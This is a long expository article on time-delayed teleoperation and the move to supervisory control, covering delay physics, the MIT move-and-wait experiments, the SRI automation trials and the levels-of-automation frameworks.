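# Time-delayed teleoperation and the shift to supervisory control

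## Remote control and the delays it meets

In teleoperation, a person controls a machine from a distance. People use it for places they cannot enter or would rather stay out of, such as shielded rooms with radioactive material, the sea floor, Earth orbit, the surface of Mars, and the inside of a patient during keyhole surgery. Commands go out over a link, the machine moves, and pictures, measurements or forces come back. The time from sending a command to seeing its effect is the round-trip delay. When it is short, working the machine feels a little like using a long tool. As the delay grows, the feedback is more out of date when it reaches the operator, and steering movement by movement gets slow and then stops working. From the 1960s on, engineers mostly responded by having a computer at the machine make the quick corrections while people set goals, watched and stepped in when needed.

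### Goertz's arms

The field began with the problem of handling radioactive material from behind a shielding wall, which involved no time delay. Raymond Goertz, an engineer at Argonne National Laboratory in Illinois, faced this problem in the 1940s. Argonne's electric manipulator of the late 1940s had a separate switch for each motion. It could carry loads from place to place, but Goertz recalled in *Human Factors in Design of Remote-Handling Equipment* that its operators worked mostly by trial and error, with none of the smoothness of a hand.

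His remedy was a second arm. The operator held one arm, the leader, and a similar arm behind the wall, the follower, copied its movements. (Older papers call them master and slave.) Cables, gears and linkages joined the two, so there was almost no delay. Argonne's summary of the first such machine, *Master-Slave Manipulator*, describes the remote hands as following the operator's "in complete synchronism". The linkage also carried force back to the operator, who could feel when the follower touched something. Engineers call this two-way exchange of motion and force bilateral control. Goertz considered the returning force very important because he saw manipulation as "a series of collisions with motions and forces mixed in", and an arm that does not yield on contact can do damage.

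Even this was slow compared with a bare hand. The Aerospace Medical Laboratory timed Argonne's Model 8, a later mechanical version, and found that jobs took six to ten times as long as by hand. Goertz thought this understated the gap, because the testers had picked only jobs the arm could do. He estimated that the switch-driven machine was roughly ten times slower still. If both ratios hold for the same job, that machine took about eighty times as long as a hand. None of this slowness came from the link, so any time lost to a delay would add to it.

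Mechanical linkages kept the operator close to the work, and Goertz's group was soon building electric ones, in which paired motors transmitted a push at either end to the other. NASA described a later model in which a single electric cable joined the two arms and the operator could choose to feel all of the force or only a fraction. The MIT engineer Thomas Sheridan points out in *Teleoperation, Telepresence, and Telerobotics* that adding closed-circuit television allowed the operator to be any distance away. The method had hardly changed, but a signal can travel much farther than a steel cable can pull, and over a long enough distance it arrives with a delay.

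### Direct, shared and supervisory control

Every controlled movement runs in a loop that measures where the arm is, compares that with where it should be, sends a correction and measures again. Methods of remote control differ mainly in where this loop runs.

Under direct control, the person commands each movement and gets no automatic help. Goertz's arms worked this way. Under shared control, the person still commands the movement, but the machine adds corrections. *Telerobotics*, by Niemeyer, Preusche and colleagues, describes a proposal for surgery on a beating heart in which the robot senses the heart's motion and adds it to the surgeon's, so the surgeon can work as if the heart were still. Software can also help at the operator's end by holding the leader arm to a line or keeping it out of a region, much as a ruler guides a pencil.

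Under supervisory control, the machine closes the control loop, while a person gives it goals or short programs and monitors it from time to time. In Sheridan's definition, which Niemeyer and colleagues quote, people program now and then, and receive information continually from, a computer "that itself closes an autonomous control loop through artificial effectors and sensors". Effectors are the parts that act, such as motors and grippers. Because the computer closes the loop itself, it makes corrections without waiting for a person. Whether people can receive information continually depends on the link. *Space Telerobotics* (Fong, Zumbado and colleagues, 2013) describes the operator as both commanding and monitoring only intermittently, which fits a Mars rover better because its reports also come in batches.

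*Supervisory Autonomous Local-Remote Control System Design*, by Zimmerman and Backes, describes a system from NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory (JPL) meant for robots on the then-planned Space Station. The system divides the work between an operator on the ground and a computer at the robot. The operator builds a sequence of commands, can rehearse it in a simulator, and sends it up. The computer runs the sequence and monitors the sensors. If the force on the arm exceeds a set limit, the computer runs a prepared reflex, clears the remaining commands and reports which reflex it used to the operator, who receives the report seconds after the arm has reacted.

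Direct, shared and supervisory control are points on one range, and real systems often use more than one. JPL's operators could drive the arm by hand, share control with it or supervise it, depending on the job. Direct control survives partly because, as Niemeyer and colleagues note, autonomous machines are hard to build. Sheridan notes that supervisory control helped even without a transmission delay, when avoiding a collision or catching a slipping object required a faster reaction than the distant operator could manage.

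### Why late information misleads

Suppose an operator moves a remote gripper towards a bolt at five centimetres a second and sends a stop command when the picture shows the gripper at the bolt. The picture takes time to reach the operator, and the command takes time to get back. If these delays total one second, the gripper stops five centimetres past the bolt. The overshoot is speed times delay, so at the same speed it would be one millimetre with a round trip of 20 milliseconds and thirty centimetres with a round trip of six seconds.

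The correction then overshoots for the same reason. The operator sees the gripper too far to the right, brings it back at the same speed, and stops when the picture shows it on target. By then the gripper is five centimetres too far to the left. Each command was correct for the picture that prompted it. An operator who reacts more strongly to a bigger error can make each swing larger than the last.

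Penin and Matsumoto (2002) explain the general problem as one of timing in *Teleoperation With Time Delay*, a survey for Japan's National Aerospace Laboratory. A correction should oppose the error, but if it arrives half a swing late, the error has changed sign and the push that should have slowed the arm speeds it up. If this happens every swing, it keeps adding energy and the arm becomes unstable. The crude remedy is to work gently and slowly, so that little can go wrong within one delay. Operators can also make a short move, then stop and wait for the picture to catch up, which is safe but very tedious.

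Delayed force feedback is worse than delayed pictures because an operator can ignore an old picture or wait for a new one, but an old force pushes on the hand that is steering. Sheridan reports that both theory and experiment had ruled out continuously feeding delayed force back to that hand, at least in the simple arrangement used at the time.

### Where the time goes

Engineers cannot remove the part of the delay that comes from the signal's travel time. Radio signals travel about 300,000 kilometres a second. ASU News' *New virtual approach to science in space* (2017) gives a delay of 1.3 seconds each way to the Moon, or 2.6 seconds for the round trip. For Mars it gives 5 to 40 minutes without saying whether that is one way or both. It must be both, because Mars is between about 55 million and 400 million kilometres away, which makes the delay 3 to 22 minutes one way and about 6 to 44 minutes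 for the round trip. *Quantifying Operational Constraints of Low-Latency Telerobotics for Planetary Surface Operations* (2017) lists 8.6 to 40 minutes for the Curiosity rover, which is consistent with a round trip. Underwater vehicles that communicate by sound face delays of several seconds at a range of just three kilometres, because sound travels through water at only about 1,500 metres a second (Penin and Matsumoto say 1,700, which is rather high).

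On a direct link to low Earth orbit, equipment adds more delay than distance does. The International Space Station flies about 400 kilometres up, and a radio signal gets there and back in under three milliseconds when the station is overhead. The German Aerospace Center (DLR, 2015) put the delay on its own direct link at about 30 milliseconds. ROKVISS, a small DLR robot arm that worked outside the station from 2004 to 2010, had a delay of about 20 milliseconds. Penin and Matsumoto's statement that the delay in low orbit is always at least 0.4 seconds is therefore too strong, though 0.4 seconds is a reasonable minimum for a signal that goes through a relay satellite.

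Relay satellites sit in geostationary orbit, some 36,000 kilometres above the equator. Purschke, Harder and Fleischner, in *Demonstration of a Ka-Band communication path for On-Orbit Servicing*, put one trip up to the relay and down again at about a quarter of a second, and two trips at about half a second. A JPL abstract, *Time-delayed operation of a telerobot via geosynchronous relay*, gives half a second to two seconds, depending on the number of relays. Penin and Matsumoto report 5 to 7 seconds in practice, and Zimmerman and Backes expected 8 to 9 for the Space Station. Most of this longer delay comes from the computers and ground stations that process, package and forward the data. These figures date from the 1990s, and this part of the delay can be reduced, unlike the delay caused by the distance to Mars. In 2011 Purschke and colleagues were building a test bed to find out whether the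 whole loop could stay under 700 milliseconds, which left about 200 milliseconds for everything other than signal travel.

Operators use relays because a direct link lasts only while the spacecraft is above the ground station's horizon. DLR (2005) tested ROKVISS with force feedback during a pass of about six minutes. When a cosmonaut on the space station first tried a force-feedback joystick over DLR's link, DLR (2015) waited almost five minutes for the connection and then had four minutes for the test. A relay keeps a low-orbit satellite in reach for about half an orbit. Danish Aerospace Company's *Haptics 2* describes a station experiment that could use either route, with the direct link having less delay but carrying far less data than the relay. Mission planners have to choose between a few minutes of contact with a short delay and a much longer period with a longer delay. A command that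 misses the window has to wait for the next one, which can take far longer than the signal's travel time.

People then have to decide what to do. At a joystick this takes a fraction of a second; *Quantifying Operational Constraints of Low-Latency Telerobotics for Planetary Surface Operations* puts the minimum human response time at about 0.2 seconds, ten times the delay on the ROKVISS link. For a planetary rover, a team has to study the data and work out each move. Round-trip delay, strictly defined, excludes this decision time, but the machine still has to wait for the decision.

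| Route | Typical round-trip delay | What takes the time | Contact |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct link to low orbit | about 20 to 30 milliseconds | travel and electronics | a few minutes per pass |
| Low orbit through relay stations | about 5 to 7 seconds (1990s practice) | mostly processing and forwarding; about half a second of travel per relay | about half an orbit |
| Moon, near side | about 2.6 seconds of travel alone | travel, with processing on top | while the Moon is above a station's horizon |
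| Mars | about 6 to 44 minutes of travel alone | travel, then planning on Earth | often one command session a day |

The delays in the table do not depend on distance alone. The Moon is nearly a thousand times farther away than the space station, yet a signal can get there and back in half the time that a relayed command to low orbit took. A signal to Mars takes minutes, but a rover that receives new commands once a day has a working delay much closer to a day.

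How much delay an operator can tolerate depends on the kind of feedback. Fong and colleagues allow force feedback with live stereo video only at 25 milliseconds or less, and DLR, at 30 milliseconds, needed a special control scheme to prevent growing oscillations in the arms. People can tolerate longer delays in video. Purschke and colleagues cite 700 milliseconds as the point where people lose the feeling of being at the remote site, while according to the JPL abstract, performance suffers beyond a few hundred milliseconds. *Quantifying Operational Constraints of Low-Latency Telerobotics for Planetary Surface Operations* reasons from a human response time of 0.2 seconds that people cannot tell a delay of around half a second from live feedback. That seems doubtful, because reaction time differs from the smallest lag a person can notice while moving a hand, and the force-feedback limits are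 far lower.

### What to compare from case to case

The delay is the first thing to establish about any remote machine, and it should include the gaps in contact and the time people spend deciding. How much the machine must do for itself depends on how long the delay is compared with how fast the surroundings change. A rover parked in front of a rock on Mars can wait a day for instructions, because the rock will probably look the same tomorrow. When a part is slipping out of a gripper, the correction has to come in less than half a second.

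The machine can be left to decide very little on its own. People chose what the JPL arm should pick up and in what order, while the arm determined when to stop pushing. Such decisions are only as good as the sensors they rely on. Niemeyer and colleagues note that one style of supervisory control, in which operators prepare a task in simulation and send it to the robot, assumes that the robot's sensors can provide enough information about the real site.

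The consequences of a mistake also matter, as does whether anyone can undo it. An arm that drops a block in a laboratory sets the work back a minute. Fong and colleagues describe space robots as one-off machines that are extremely expensive and difficult or impossible to repair, so operators run them very cautiously and within strict limits. Delay also makes mistakes worse because, unless the machine can stop itself, a wrong action continues to have effects until news of it reaches a person and the correction travels back.

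## The MIT experiments on handling objects through a delay

William Ferrell, a doctoral student working under Thomas Sheridan at MIT, showed that operators could handle objects remotely despite a delay of a few seconds. Until then, people had guessed that such a delay would make remote handling impossible, according to McCandlish's *A Computer Simulation Experiment of Supervisory Control of Remote Manipulation* (1967). The guess was reasonable, because an operator who steers continuously from old pictures overshoots, corrects late and overshoots again. Sheridan and Ferrell described an early experiment in *Remote Manipulative Control with Transmission Delay* (1963). Ferrell took the work further in his thesis, *Remote manipulation with transmission delay* (1964), and in a 1965 article of the same title.

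### Moving blind, then looking

The apparatus was a "minimal manipulator", whose gripper could open, close and move in two directions. The follower copied the operator's movements of the leader after a delay, which Sheridan and Ferrell set to 0, 1.0, 2.1 or 3.2 seconds. The operator had a clear view of the follower and had to grasp a small block with it. The commands were delayed, but the view was live. For the operator, this is much the same as sending live commands and seeing a delayed picture, as long as nothing else in the scene moves, because either way the gripper appears to move only after the delay.

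Most operators worked out the same strategy on their own, which Ferrell called "move-and-wait". They made a movement towards the block, held still until they saw the gripper catch up, checked how far off it was, and moved again. Engineers call each of these movements "open loop" because the operator makes it without feedback.

Waiting works because it removes the cause of the swings. An operator who has waited for everything to settle sees the actual error and can aim the next movement at the right place. That movement may still miss through ordinary human inaccuracy, but the operator will see the miss on the next look.

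If operators only need to look between movements, losing the picture during a movement should matter little. McCandlish found some evidence for this in an experiment where operators used knobs to drive a pair of fingers on a computer screen, picking up a block and putting it in a hole. They did not seem to do worse when they saw the scene only intermittently, or when information about how fast things were moving was removed. McCandlish suggested that a low-capacity link might therefore be enough, or that several operators might take turns on one channel. His task was simple and two-dimensional, so the evidence is suggestive at best.

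### How long a job takes

Move-and-wait makes the cost of a delay easy to calculate. The time for a job is the time it would take anyway, plus the time spent waiting:

T = t₀(I) + N(I) × (r + d)

- T is the total completion time with the delay.
- t₀ is the time the same job takes with no delay.
- N is the number of waits, including the last one, in which the operator checks that the job is done.
- r is the operator's reaction time, which Sheridan and Ferrell set at 0.2 seconds.
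- d is the round-trip delay.
- I is an index of how difficult the job is. Both t₀ and N depend on it.

The index is the base-two logarithm of the ratio between the distance the gripper has to travel and the tolerance at the end. Moving 16 centimetres and stopping within one centimetre gives a ratio of 16 and an index of 4. Halving the tolerance or doubling the distance raises the index to 5. Ferrell found that the number of waits rose linearly with this index.

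A logarithm makes intuitive sense if each blind movement leaves an error of about a quarter of the distance it covered. The first movement would reduce the remaining distance from 16 centimetres to 4, and the second would reduce it to 1. A task with a ratio of 64 instead of 16 would need only one more movement, although it requires four times the precision. People are less regular than this. Ferrell used a simple statistical model to predict the number of movements for positioning in one dimension, and his results agreed with it.

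Neither t₀ nor N depends on the delay, so an experimenter can measure both in a laboratory with no delay and then predict how long the job will take through a slow link. Sheridan and Ferrell claimed this only "under certain circumstances". Ferrell modified the method and reported accurate predictions.

For example, a job that needs 10 seconds of movement and 6 waits takes about 29 seconds with a delay of 3 seconds, because each wait lasts 3.2 seconds (10 + 6 × 3.2). With a delay of 20 minutes, a plausible figure for Mars, the same job takes 10 + 6 × 1,200.2 seconds, or almost exactly two hours, although the arm still moves for only 10 seconds.

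A faster arm would hardly help at the longer delay. Doubling its speed saves five seconds out of two hours, whereas removing one wait saves twenty minutes. How much the machine can do between the operator's looks matters more, which is also an argument for supervisory control.

### Black's test with a full arm

Ferrell's gripper moved in only two directions and could not turn, so it was unclear whether his results would hold for a realistic arm. Black (1970), another of Sheridan's students, examined this in a master's thesis, *Factorial Study of Remote Manipulation with Transmission Time Delay*. Black used Argonne's E-2, an electric leader-and-follower arm with six degrees of freedom, meaning its hand could move along three axes and turn about three. The E-2 normally returned force to the operator, but Black switched that off.

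Two video recorders produced the delay. The first taped the picture from a camera above the table, and the tape then ran across to the second, which played it back. The recording and playback heads were 26.25 inches apart and the tape moved at 7.5 inches a second, so the operator saw everything 3.5 seconds late. Black surrounded the operator with black drapes and played white noise into a headset, because the whine of the motors or the sound of a falling block would have arrived without delay. The tapes also let Black review every trial, retime its parts and count the waits.

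Three students, none of whom had used a remote arm before, each practised for four and a half hours. Black gave them three jobs, each at two scales:

| Job | Easier version | Harder version |
|---|---|---|
| Stack one cube on another | cubes 3.8 cm wide | cubes 1.3 cm wide |
| Move a peg from one hole to another | 12.7 mm of clearance | 3.2 mm of clearance |
| Fit a plate with a hole over an upright peg | 12.7 mm of clearance | 3.2 mm of clearance |

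Each student did each version ten times with the delay and ten times without, for a total of 360 trials. Black varied the starting positions so that nobody could memorize the movements. He paid the students a fixed amount for each session of twenty trials, which gave them a reason to work quickly and avoid mistakes that meant repeating a trial.

Black had not told the subjects about move-and-wait, but all of them adopted it, as had everyone in his preliminary trials. Their first movements were too large in every direction, but they improved with practice.

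The delay made the jobs take about ten times as long, and in four of the six versions the factor was within ten per cent of that. In the preliminary trials, moving a peg took roughly 5 to 8 seconds without the delay and stacking three blocks took 11 to 15, while delayed runs took from about 50 seconds to over two minutes. Black called the factor of ten a coincidence, since a different delay would have produced a different factor. It is much larger than the factor of three in the illustration above because his jobs were short but fiddly. If the formula held exactly, a five-second job that stretched to fifty seconds would contain about twelve waits.

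Black divided every job into grasping the object, transporting it, and positioning it. With the delay, positioning took up a larger share of the time and transport a smaller one, while the share spent on grasping hardly changed. An operator can carry a block across the table in one large, careless movement, but lining it up takes many small movements with a wait after each. Caution also slowed transport. With the delay, the students took 1.9 seconds longer, on average, to transport the peg when the hole was small. Black pointed out that one extra wait in every two trials would account for the difference.

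Black concluded that delay does the most harm where a job needs the most precision. The evidence for this is good but not entirely consistent. With the plate, the size of the hole made a clear difference to positioning time only when he added the delay. With the peg, it made a clear difference only without the delay. The three students differed in how much the size of the hole affected them, which left Black with a much weaker statistical test. The flat television picture also made it hard to tell whether the peg was over the hole or behind it. Without the delay, the students had moved the peg about until it looked right, but this was impossible when each movement took 3.5 seconds to appear. The share of time spent on positioning is probably better evidence, because it rose with the delay in all three jobs.

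Black also plotted average completion time against the average number of waits and, like Ferrell, got very nearly a straight line. This confirms Ferrell's result less strongly than it seems to, because when every wait lasts at least 3.5 seconds, the total time is almost certain to rise with the number of waits. And because Black used only one delay, he could not check Ferrell's more interesting claim, that the number of waits stays the same when the delay changes. He did show that people can work a full arm this way. Completion times varied more with the delay than without it, by 40 to 50 per cent relative to their average, apparently because the number of waits varied from run to run. The formula therefore predicts the average completion time better than the time of a single attempt.

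Waiting was physically hard because the follower copied whatever the leader did, so the operator had to hold the leader perfectly still for 3.5 seconds at a time. Hands drift, and breathing alone could move the arm enough to spoil a fine alignment, even when the students steadied the leader with their other hand. Tiredness made the problem worse, and a longer delay would too. Black recommended a brake, worked from the fingertips, that would lock the arm during each wait. He also wanted operators to be able to lock only some directions, so that they could keep a good position in one while correcting another.

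### The delay at which performance first falls

The formula does not apply to short delays, such as a twentieth of a second, because people keep steering instead of stopping to wait. Even with no delay, it would add six reaction times to the ten-second job above. There must be some delay at which continuous steering starts to get worse, and a longer one at which people give it up.

Ferrell and his co-workers found that operators steering continuously could not keep hand and eye coordinated even at a delay of 0.3 seconds. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *The Effects of Communication Delay on Human Performance and Neurocognitive Responses*, found the first measurable loss at about the same delay. Ten people used a joystick to drive a simulated wheeled robot along a route, at delays from 0 to 500 milliseconds in steps of 100. Speed and accuracy both first dropped significantly between 200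 and 300 milliseconds. The drivers also wore caps that recorded their brains' electrical activity, and signals that usually accompany mental effort changed at shorter delays, between 100 and 200 milliseconds. That fits badly with the estimate, mentioned earlier, that people cannot tell a delay of half a second from live feedback.

Chen and colleagues also recommend 400 milliseconds as the longest allowable delay, arguing that speed and brain signals levelled off there. This is much less convincing. With ten drivers, their data cannot distinguish a levelling off from a further drop about as large as the one between 200 and 300 milliseconds. And if performance did stop getting worse at 400, that would be a strange limit, since most of the damage would already have happened.

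Research on remote surgery has produced a much higher figure. *Determining the Threshold of Time-Delay for Teleoperation Accuracy and Efficiency* proposed a threshold of 1.5 to 2.0 seconds, based on tests in which volunteers steered the tip of a robot arm through a course of eight gates with added delays of up to 2.5 seconds. Beyond 1.5 seconds, people began pausing between movements, which took longer but kept them on the path. When the experimenters set a 90-second limit for the course, accuracy got worse and some people could not finish.

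The two results conflict less than they appear to. In the main trials of the surgical study, the video link already had a delay of a quarter to half a second before the experimenters added any. Its "no delay" condition was therefore at or beyond the point where Chen's drivers had started to slow down, so the study could not have detected a loss of performance at shorter delays. Its threshold is better read as the point where people switch to move-and-wait. Experience and the task also matter. Practised teleoperators did substantially better than novices, and earlier surgical studies had proposed limits from 250 milliseconds to one second, depending on the task and the robot.

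### Moving objects and contact

Ferrell's formula assumes that the scene does not change during a wait. This is true of blocks on a table but not of a slowly turning satellite. If an object drifts at one centimetre a second and the delay is three seconds, it will be three centimetres from where the picture shows it by the time a new command takes effect. An operator who needs to be within one centimetre has to predict where the object will be, because smaller and more careful movements do not reduce the error that each wait creates. The formula was useful because the number of waits did not depend on the delay, which is no longer true when the object is moving.

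The formula also accounts only for time, not for what the arm is pressing on while the operator waits. Black's students regularly lowered the leader a little too far, which drove the follower's jaws hard against the table, where they stuck and could move only up. With no force feedback and a delayed picture, the student could not tell how hard the jaws were pressing, and sometimes moved and waited several times before finding out what was wrong. The wooden blocks and laboratory table could withstand this pressure, but it might damage a spacecraft.

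Black thought that even a very simple visual display of the force would help, and it would avoid the instability caused by sending delayed force back to the operator's hand. But the display is also delayed, so the arm keeps pushing until the operator has seen it and responded. Sheridan's (1993) review of thirty years of such research, *Space teleoperation through time delay*, includes the option of switching to control at the machine itself when the arm makes contact, so that the arm can yield without waiting for the operator.

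## The 1967 proposal to supervise instead of steer

An arm that yields on contact without waiting for its operator already makes one small decision by itself. Ferrell and Sheridan (1967), in *Supervisory control of remote manipulation*, proposed leaving many more decisions to the machine. Space flight required machines that could do complicated jobs on the Moon and beyond on command from Earth. Ferrell and Sheridan saw the delay and the operator's inability to observe the surroundings directly as obstacles. Their solution was a remote unit run by a computer, "capable of making limited decisions of its own but supervised from home base".

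A computer at the machine can react without waiting for signals to cross the link, and it can use information that a television picture doesn't show clearly, such as whether a block is resting on the ground or hanging just above it.

In Sheridan's later description, the person sends goals, constraints, plans and instructions for what to do if something goes wrong over the link. The machine reports what it has accomplished and any difficulties it has met, and sends raw sensor data if the person asks for it. A second computer, next to the person, puts the reports into readable form, makes predictions and offers advice. One person at such a station can supervise several machines.

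In his MIT thesis of June 1966, McCandlish hoped that an operator could issue complex instructions and the machine would either carry them out or ask for more. He saw a drawback in that the operator has to put each request into terms the machine can process, and he quoted a warning that this takes more work, not less, as the machine's language gets closer to ordinary speech.

### One command from start to finish

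McCandlish's on-screen task, in which a pair of fingers puts a block in a hole, was simple enough that one can follow a command all the way through. He wrote three short programs, or routines, for the parts that needed the most precision: picking up the block, finding the hole, and setting the block down. They relied on simulated sensors for touch inside the fingers, load on the ground, and speed. The search for the hole worked like this:

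1. The operator brings the block to the left of the hole and flips a switch. That is the whole command, and it takes effect after the delay.
2. The computer stops all movement, then lowers the block until a sensor registers that it is on the ground. It records the height.
3. It lifts the block, moves it a step to the right and lowers it again.
4. If the block touches the ground at the recorded height, it is not over the hole, and the computer repeats step 3. If the block sinks below that height, the computer stops.
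5. The computer returns control to the operator, who checks the picture and flips another switch to start the routine that lowers and releases the block.

It is much like tapping along a pavement with a stick to find the kerb. Steps 2 to 4 can involve many corrections, but none of them has to cross the link. While the routine ran, the computer ignored the operator's knobs, though the operator could switch the routine off.

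The machine's decisions were limited. The simulated ground had two holes, and the routine would have stopped at any dip it reached, so the operator still had to choose the right hole.

### What a larger command saves

Under the waiting formula, every pause to look costs the operator's reaction time plus the delay, r + d. Suppose a routine replaces k of these pauses with one, but takes e seconds longer to run than the same movements would by hand. The time it saves is

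(k − 1) × (r + d) − e

Say that finding the hole by hand takes six pauses, and that the routine is slow and adds 20 seconds. With the usual reaction time of 0.2 seconds:

- With no delay, the routine removes one second of waiting and adds 20 seconds of running, so it loses 19 seconds.
- With a delay of 12.8 seconds, it removes 65 seconds of waiting and comes out 45 seconds ahead.
- With a delay of 20 minutes, it saves almost 100 minutes, and its slowness hardly matters.

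This assumes that the routine works and that the operator lets it finish. An operator who breaks the job into stages and checks each one brings back some of the pauses. A large command must also include good stopping conditions, because the operator's order to stop arrives late.

### The MIT simulation

McCandlish first had three people do the block task entirely by hand, at delays of up to 12.8 seconds. Average times were 72 to 91 seconds without a delay and 230 to 287 seconds with the longest delay. The work was hard, and a visiting audience once applauded when an operator finished a run.

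He then gave two of them the routines to call in sequence. He measured completion time, failed attempts, and the number of commands, counting every change of a knob or switch. He took the number of commands as a measure of how much attention the task needed. These are the averages for the two operators, whom he identified by initials:

| Delay and method | D.B., time | D.B., commands | K.C., time | K.C., commands |
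|---|---|---|---|---|
| No delay, by hand | 90 s | 20.0 | 91 s | 22.0 |
| No delay, all three routines | 140 s | 18.7 | 129 s | 17.1 |
| 12.8 s delay, by hand | 260 s, later 210 s | 32.2, later 30.3 | 230 s | 24.2 |
| 12.8 s delay, all three routines | 207 s | 20.5 | 286 s | 16.4 |

With the long delay, the routines cut the number of commands by about a third for both operators (using D.B.'s later set, which he did after more practice). Both said the routines were very useful and made the task much easier, and McCandlish thought the operators looked less strained. Without the delay, the routines made the job about 50% longer, which annoyed the operators.

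The routines did not reliably save time, even with the long delay. D.B. was about as fast with them as without, and K.C. was nearly a minute slower. McCandlish had expected the routines to remove many of the waits, but the operators still waited. They tended to want to see the picture while a routine was running, to reassure themselves that it was working correctly.

Without a delay, the routines added 38 to 49 seconds to the job. With a 12.8-second delay, each wait adds about 13 seconds under the formula, so the routines had to remove three or four waits to break even. D.B. seems to have removed about that many, and K.C. seems to have removed none.

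This is weak evidence that supervisory control doesn't save time, because there were only two operators and McCandlish had told them to use as few commands as they could and not to hurry. It is better evidence that supervising was less demanding, although the operators were following his instructions when they used fewer commands.

The operators also began to rely on the routines. In early trials they assumed that the job was now automatic and they only had to press switches, but they still had to judge distances and speeds. McCandlish thought the failed attempts were some evidence of carelessness, though his statistical test found no significant difference. Once D.B. had got used to the routines, he objected to working without them at the long delay. When he did work without them, he finished faster than he had before he ever used them, but with ten failed attempts instead of four.

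### A nut and bolt at SRI

A group at the Stanford Research Institute (SRI) in California got a much larger saving in the early 1970s, using a real arm with seven joints. Hill and Bliss, in *A Computer Assisted Teleoperator Control Station With Tactile Feedback*, describe a small computer that ran the operator's station, the remote station and the delay between them. The operator could use three levels of control:

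- **Manual.** The operator moved the arm directly, with knobs or with a brace worn on the operator's own arm.
- **Single instructions.** The operator typed two characters, one for a test and one for an action, such as "if the thumb sensor is closed, open the jaws". Six tests and seventeen actions gave 102 possible instructions.
- **Programs.** The operator typed the name of a stored list of instructions, and the remote computer worked through it.

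Even single instructions could reduce waiting if the operator sent several together. To touch an object without knocking it away, the operator could send three at once: check the fingertip sensor, stop the arm on contact, then open the jaws. The operator would then wait through the delay once instead of three times.

Hill and Bliss tested the programs on unscrewing a nut from a 16-millimetre bolt and dropping it into a small container about 40 centimetres away. The operator first moved the arm by hand to the container and to a test position just behind the nut, and saved both positions. The operator then gripped the nut and started the program, which turned the nut and pulled it toward the test position with reduced force. If the jaws did not get there, the nut was still attached, so the program moved them back, opened them, rotated the wrist the other way, gripped the nut again and repeated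 the process. When the jaws reached the test position, the program carried the nut to the container and dropped it.

One person did the job twice under each of four conditions: by hand or with the program, and with no delay or a 2.6-second delay, about the time a signal takes to travel to the Moon and back. Using the program was faster both with and without the delay. With the delay, it cut the time by a factor of more than five. The program's own part of the job took equally long with and without the delay because it didn't require any signals to cross the link.

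The test was very small, and the initials of its only subject, JH, suggest that he was Hill himself. But the gap between the SRI and MIT results is about what the formula predicts. Unscrewing a nut takes several turns, each with a grip, twist, release and return, so one command replaced many waits. Each MIT routine replaced only a few waits and ran slowly. The benefit of supervision therefore depends on the job as well as the delay, and is greatest for repetitive jobs with a clear test for success.

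### Ten levels of automation

Both groups had moved some decisions to the machine and kept others for the person. Sheridan and Verplank (1978), in *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, a review of how people and computers might share the control of undersea vehicles and their arms, produced a scale for describing how far a designer had gone. It has ten levels, and most people know it in the wording that Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000), in *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, gave it. The right-hand column applies it to an undersea arm that has to grip a cable:

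| Level | What the computer does | Choosing where to grip the cable |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Gives no help | The operator picks a spot by eye |
| 2 | Offers all the options | It marks every spot within reach |
| 3 | Narrows them to a few | It marks the three best |
| 4 | Suggests one | It marks one |
| 5 | Acts if the person approves | It waits for a yes, then grips |
| 6 | Gives the person a limited time to veto | It grips after a minute unless the operator objects |
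| 7 | Acts, then always reports | It grips and says where |
| 8 | Acts, and reports if asked | It grips and keeps a record |
| 9 | Acts, and reports if it judges that it should | It reports only an unusual grip |
| 10 | Decides and acts, ignoring the person | It grips, and the operator has no say |

Delay affects some levels much more than others. At levels 2 to 5 nothing happens until the person answers, so every decision takes at least one round trip. Level 6 works only if the time allowed for a veto is longer than the round trip plus the time the person needs to think. On a Mars link with a 20-minute delay, a five-minute veto period ends before anyone can object, so the machine is in effect at level 7. From level 7 upwards the machine does not wait, and people can only correct what it has already done.

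Real systems are hard to place on the scale because different parts of a task can fall at different levels, and averaging those levels would be meaningless. In McCandlish's hole search, the operator chose the hole without any help, which is level 1. The computer then decided by itself whether to take another step to the right, which is level 7 or higher.

### Splitting the scale by function

Parasuraman and colleagues dealt with this by dividing a task into four functions: gathering information, analysing it, deciding what to do, and carrying out the decision. Each function has its own range from fully manual to fully automatic, so a design has four settings instead of one. The nut-and-bolt job might look like this at three degrees of automation, of which SRI tested the first two:

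| Function | By hand | SRI's program | A more automatic version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gathering information | The person watches the nut | The person finds the nut, and the arm's joints register how far the jaws get | Cameras find the nut |
| Analysis | The person judges whether it is loose | The program infers this from the jaws' position | The program also checks for damage |
| Decision | The person decides everything | The person chooses the nut and the container, and the program decides on another turn | The program chooses the next nut, and the person can veto it |
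| Action | The person turns each joint | The arm turns, pulls and drops the nut | The same |

The last two columns have the same setting for action but differ in who chooses the nut. A single number would not show this difference, which matters a great deal if removing the wrong nut would be a disaster.

Parasuraman and colleagues recommended choosing the settings by first looking at how a design affects its users' workload and awareness of the situation, and whether it makes them complacent or causes them to lose skill. The designer then considers how reliable the automation is and how bad the results of a wrong decision would be. This approach reflects their view that automation changes what people do and can give them new work in coordinating with the machine, so a designer cannot hand a function to the computer and assume the rest of the job stays the same.

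### When people only watch

The usual objection to supervisory control is that it leaves people with a job they do badly. The US National Research Council's *Supervisory Control Systems* (1983) describes a growing number of jobs that gave operators "very high levels of responsibility and very little to do". Bainbridge's *Ironies of Automation* (1983) explains why such jobs go wrong, drawing mostly on industrial process plants and partly on flight decks.

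Designers often automate because they consider people unreliable, but they leave people the tasks they could not work out how to automate. One of these is taking over when something goes wrong. An experienced operator can move a process to a new setting smoothly, with very few actions, while a beginner makes it swing around the target. Skill fades without use, so someone who has watched an automatic process for years may have become a beginner again. That person has to take over just when the process is behaving strangely and controlling it takes more skill than usual.

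Move-and-wait is a close parallel, because it depends on aiming each movement well without feedback. According to Bainbridge, an operator who is out of practice has to wait for feedback instead, and then cannot easily tell whether an odd result comes from a system fault or a clumsy correction. On a delayed link, each extra check for feedback adds a full round trip of delay.

Knowing the current situation is a separate problem. Bainbridge reported that operators who ran a process by hand might come in 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what it was doing. Someone who has to take over suddenly doesn't have that time and must act on very little information.

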